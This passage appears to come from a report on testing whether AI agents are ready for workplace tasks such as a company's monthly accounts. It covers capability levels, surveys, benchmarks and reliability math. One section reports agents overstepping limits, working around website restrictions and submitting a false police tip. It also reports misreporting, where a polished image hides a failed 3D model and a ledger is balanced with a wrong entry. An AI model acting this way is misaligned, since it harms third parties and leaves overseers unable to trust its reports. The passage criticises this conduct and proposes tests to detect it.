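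A third proposal makes quick adaptation the main requirement. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) define "Work on Command" as the ability to respond at any time to changes in the task or the surroundings, including new goals and new prohibitions, while using whatever is relevant from earlier tasks. In their example, a factory system is assembling widget X when someone tells it to stop at once and make Y, with a few new tools and a list of defects to avoid. Such a system must adapt on the job, meet deadlines, generalise from what it knows, and keep old skills as it gains new ones. Steunebrink and colleagues also want it to respect safety constraints and to be explainable and auditable.

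In the accounts example, the finance director might interrupt the monthly close to ask for a cash forecast by three o'clock and tell the agent not to contact any suppliers. A tester could record how long the agent takes to switch to the forecast, how much finished work it reuses, and whether it cancels a supplier email it had already scheduled. Of the three proposals, this one is closest to the two-part definition, because the agent has to set new subgoals immediately and draw on experience. It also covers constraints, which the two-part definition doesn't.

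Steunebrink and colleagues argued that a deployed deep learning model can't work on command because its weights are fixed, so any significant change means retraining or downtime. That argument is much weaker now that language-model agents accept new specifications as text and can keep notes, all with fixed weights. Losing old skills, which Work on Command forbids, is still a problem, as it was for the agent that learned to ask about incomplete requests and then mostly unlearned it. Steunebrink and colleagues also give no score for Work on Command and no test results for Holon, the system they designed to achieve it. Some jobs hardly need Work on Command, since a company may close its accounts the same way for years.

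### Planning is not enough

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail at ordinary office work. They built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets, and had people with customer support experience write 150 tasks. The agents worked alone, with no limit on tool calls. Ritchie and colleagues derived five levels of ability from the agents' failures.

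| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Nova 1 Pro, looking for customers in the "gold" tier, entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
| 2 | Planning and goal formation | Two models searched the orders with a product's name in the ID field, instead of looking up the ID first |
| 3 | Adaptability | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards |
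| 4 | Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5 | Common sense | A customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to change the name instead of using it to find her |

Looking up the product's ID is a subgoal, so setting subgoals, the first half of the definition, belongs at level 2. Adapting behaviour, the second half, belongs at level 3, which covers replanning within a task. An agent can therefore do both well and still make an error such as closing the accounts for the wrong year. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, and the strongest mostly at the last two.

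The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but the order of the levels may outlast the scores. The order is not strict, though. Ritchie and colleagues based it on reading the failures and have yet to count how many belong at each level. It also partly reflects when in a task each ability becomes necessary, since a model that enters the wrong ID at the start never reaches the point where it would need common sense. Lower abilities can sometimes make up for higher ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a customer's email address, a failure of groundedness, then noticed that the search had failed and found her another way.

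Ritchie and colleagues suggest that models proficient at levels 3 and 4 may be ready for use with suitable human oversight. They cite a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and infer that such limits reflect weaknesses in the models. That is plausible given how often the models failed, although companies choose how many steps to permit, and an agent might be capable of more.

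### What workers want and what experts think possible

Employers also have to decide how much supervision a job should have. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes supervision with a five-level Human Agency Scale, on which a higher level means more human involvement. Its database, WORKBank, combines ratings of 844 computer-based tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations and 52 AI experts who build agents.

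| Level | Human involvement | Part of the monthly close |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | Matching payments whose amount and reference agree |
| H2 | Minimal input | Estimating the cost of a missing invoice |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone | Finding out why the ledger and the bank disagree |
| H4 | The agent needs a person's input to succeed | Deciding whether to dispute a bill |
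| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous involvement | Persuading an angry supplier not to end the contract |

Workers first rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do the whole task. The average rating was favourable for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey had prompted workers to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

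Workers' desire for help from agents correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of what agents could do. Shao and colleagues divide the tasks into four zones: "green light", where desire and capability are both high; "red light", where agents are capable but workers don't want them; research opportunity, where workers want help that agents can't yet give; and low priority, where desire and capability are both low. When they matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones.

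The two groups also disagreed about human involvement. They chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5%. An equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Experts thought agents could do most of the tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programming, proofreading and travel booking.

The survey asked workers how much collaboration they and the AI would need to complete the task effectively, although Shao and colleagues describe the ratings on this scale as the levels workers desired. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what AI can do rather than what people want. Workers who know a task well may see difficulties that an AI researcher doesn't, and researchers may know of AI abilities that the workers haven't tried.

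The experts' ratings are also opinions, not test results. Agreement among the experts was moderate (0.54 for capability and 0.51 for human involvement, where 1 is perfect), and their ratings are old, dating from the first half of 2025. The workers' concerns may stay relevant for longer. Among the 28% who expressed some fear or negative feeling about using AI in their daily work, the most common concern was that they couldn't trust it to be accurate or reliable. A bookkeeper with this concern may redo everything the agent does, and then the company saves nothing, however capable the agent is.

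### Tests on real work

Testing agents on work that clients have paid for avoids relying on opinions. The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

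The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the scores from Anthropic's comparison in November 2026, about a year after the index's release: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

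A rate of 41.3% means that about 59 of every 100 deliverables would fall short of the professional's, and someone would have to find out which. Software isn't yet a good substitute for a human checker. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. On 240 projects, that is 43 acceptances instead of 15. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would help a buyer compare them but not decide whether any was ready.

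The index's results are also a reason not to use time horizons as a general measure of readiness. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

OpenAI's GDPval, which also covers digital work outside coding, selects its fields partly by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their rival benchmark covers 11 of those fields, including finance. For a single employer, the choice of fields matters less than how closely the tasks resemble the job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval and the Remote Labor Index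 and expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on them rise. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

In software, a natural standard for accepting a change is whether the project's maintainer would merge it. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes by this standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% the following month, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A maintainer may reject a change that works, for instance because it duplicates existing code. Similarly, an entry in the accounts can balance but be under the wrong heading.

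Agents can also do all the engineering on a project and still produce results its owners don't want. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Those agents were highly autonomous if autonomy is measured by counting interventions in the engineering. Two questions are too few to establish a failure rate.

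Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the points. This doesn't mean they completed 65% of the jobs. A company couldn't use a set of monthly accounts that earned 13 points out of 20 if one of the missing points was for the right total.

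These tests differ in how much they leave to the agent.

| Test | What people supply | What the agent works out | Learning from one task to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop of Ritchie and colleagues | A request | Which records to search, and in what order | None, as each task is separate |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | All the steps | None, though the agent can revise its work within a project |
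| GDPval | A well-defined request | The steps to the finished work | Not part of the score |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A software project and the change to make | How to make the change | Not part of the score |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | All the engineering | Two questions are too few to show any |

In the Remote Labor Index, some of the subgoals come from a second agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it improved the results by adding a critic that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. A subgoal such as "Fix the prongs on the ring" may therefore come from the critic, and a buyer who uses the same model without one should expect worse work. None of the tests shows whether an agent would do a client's fifth project better than the first, although in most jobs that kind of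 improvement is one of the main reasons for keeping the same person. AutoBuddy goes further in one respect, because its agent has to find its own tasks in an employee's messages.

Even a perfect score on computer work would leave out much of most people's jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that "using a computer" is only one task among many in most jobs.

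### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long job. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, it finishes correctly about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If the job is a monthly accounting close, the chance of 12 correct closes in a row is below 1%. To finish all 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.74% of the time.

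Checking helps a great deal. If the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *e*, and a checker catches and corrects a share *c* of the mistakes, then over *n* steps

chance of a correct result = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps, with a checker who catches 80% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 92% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 98% |

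An agent that is right 95% of the time and has a checker finishes correctly more often than an unchecked agent that is right 98% of the time. This is a good reason to stop an agent every ten steps or so, as many of the companies in Pan and colleagues' survey do, even if it could continue.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects its own, and neither is quite true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from the address it had invented, and such recoveries raise the chance of success. But an agent that misreads a currency once may misread it in every entry, and the checker may miss all of these errors for the same reason. Testers should therefore measure success on the whole job and use the formula only for a rough estimate.

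An average may also not show whether failures are concentrated in one task or spread across several. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a stricter measure, which counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds under every variation of it. Suppose the accounts agent attempts ten payments in five bank formats each and fails five of the 50 attempts. Its average is 90%. If all five failures involve the same payment, the strict score is also 90%, and the company can give that kind of payment to a person. If they involve five different payments, the strict score is 50%, and the company can't tell which payments to watch.

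Consistency is separate from success, because an agent that fails a task every time is consistent. An agent should also take its steps in a consistent order. If it sometimes pays a supplier before posting the accounting entry and sometimes afterwards, a connection failure between the two steps will sometimes leave a payment with no entry and sometimes an entry with no payment.

### Limits, obstacles and accountability

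An agent that can adapt its behaviour to get past obstacles may also work around rules. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

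An agent that works around a restriction uses much the same skill as one that works around a supplier's closed office, because both meet an obstacle, think of another route and take it. The two-part definition counts both as choosing a subgoal, and a test of adaptability might credit both. Testing whether an agent stays within its limits requires tasks in which the right response is to stop. For example, the company could set up a copy of its systems and give the agent a task it can finish on time only by using the finance director's saved password. The copy must have no connection to the real bank, since some of the incidents Anthropic reported happened during tests.

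When an agent does stop, it has to report why. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done. An honest report that the 3D model wasn't good enough to render would have been more useful, although the evaluators would still have rejected the work. Similarly, an accounting agent that can't find the invoice for the €4,200 payment might book the payment as office supplies to make the ledger balance.

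Testers can plant obstacles, such as missing files and locked accounts, to measure how often an agent reports the ones it doesn't overcome. Suppose the agent meets 50 obstacles, properly overcomes 30, reports 14 and conceals 6. Its reporting rate is 14 out of the 20 it didn't overcome, or 70%. Dividing by all 50 would give 28%, which would penalise the agent for solving problems. Developers have little reason to improve this rate if tests give no credit for an honest report of failure.

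Somebody also has to answer for the results. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the supplier and the auditor will want an explanation from a person with the authority to correct the mistake. That person needs a record of what the agent did and why, enough time to read it, a way to reverse the payment, and prompt notice of the error. In the Philadelphia case, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The responsible person must also understand the agent. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.

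### A readiness profile for the monthly accounts

The company can now list what it would need to see before giving the agent the monthly close. The agent would match the payments, post the entries, reconcile the ledger and prepare the figures by the fourth working day. The bookkeeper would approve every payment and every email to a supplier, handle exceptions and sign off the figures. The pass marks below are examples, and a larger company might want stricter ones.

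| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Repeat 12 past months with known answers | No month with an undetected error above €500 |
| Speed | The same 12 months | Ready by the fourth working day every time |
| Coping with change | The same months with missing invoices and altered bank files | The agent resolves or reports 95% of the changes |
| Staying within limits | 200 attempts in which breaking a rule would help | No breaches |
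| Honest reporting | 50 planted obstacles | The agent reports every one it doesn't overcome |
| Accountability | The bookkeeper explains 20 random entries from the log | All 20, within ten minutes each |
| Learning | Six months alongside a copy with its memory erased | Fewer repeated questions than the copy |

The company shouldn't average these results, because speed doesn't make up for an unauthorised payment. It might drop the last requirement if its suppliers and rules seldom change. The table has no separate row for choosing subgoals. The agent needs to choose subgoals to cope with missing invoices, but the company would have no reason to object if the agent could handle them all with fixed rules.

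An agent that passes with no breaches in 200 attempts could still have a true breach rate as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A company that can't accept that rate should have the bank refuse any payment the bookkeeper hasn't approved, instead of relying on the agent to comply.

### When the less autonomous system is readier

A system with little autonomy can meet such a profile more easily than one with a lot. Suppose the company handles 600 payments a month. A narrow system matches 540 by fixed rules and passes the other 60 to the bookkeeper. A more autonomous agent resolves all but three, and writes to suppliers without asking. As before, each question costs €2 of the bookkeeper's time and each ordinary error costs €40 to correct. About once every 24 months, the autonomous agent also takes an unauthorised action, such as agreeing to new payment terms, which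 costs €3,000 to undo.

| | Narrow system | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments left to the bookkeeper | 60, costing €120 | 3, costing €6 |
| Ordinary errors | 1, costing €40 | 2, costing €80 |
| Unauthorised actions, monthly average | €0 | €125 |
| Expected monthly cost | €160 | €211 |

The narrow system is cheaper, even though it leaves 20 times as many payments to the bookkeeper. A three-month trial probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is an 88% chance of seeing no unauthorised action in that time, and the autonomous agent would then appear to cost only €86 a month. Many companies seem to prefer the narrow kind of system. In 80% of Pan and colleagues' detailed case studies, the agents followed structured workflows instead of planning freely.

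The autonomous agent would be cheaper if either of two things changed. The narrow system might pass on more than 85 payments a month, perhaps because the bank had changed its file again, or the agent might take unauthorised actions less than about once every 40 months.

The company could instead supervise the more autonomous agent more closely. Having the bookkeeper approve its action on each of the 57 difficult payments it resolves would add €28.50 a month, at 50 cents per approval. If she caught every unauthorised action, the total would be about €115, less than either system in the table. If she caught only half of them, the total would be €177, and the narrow system would again be the better choice.
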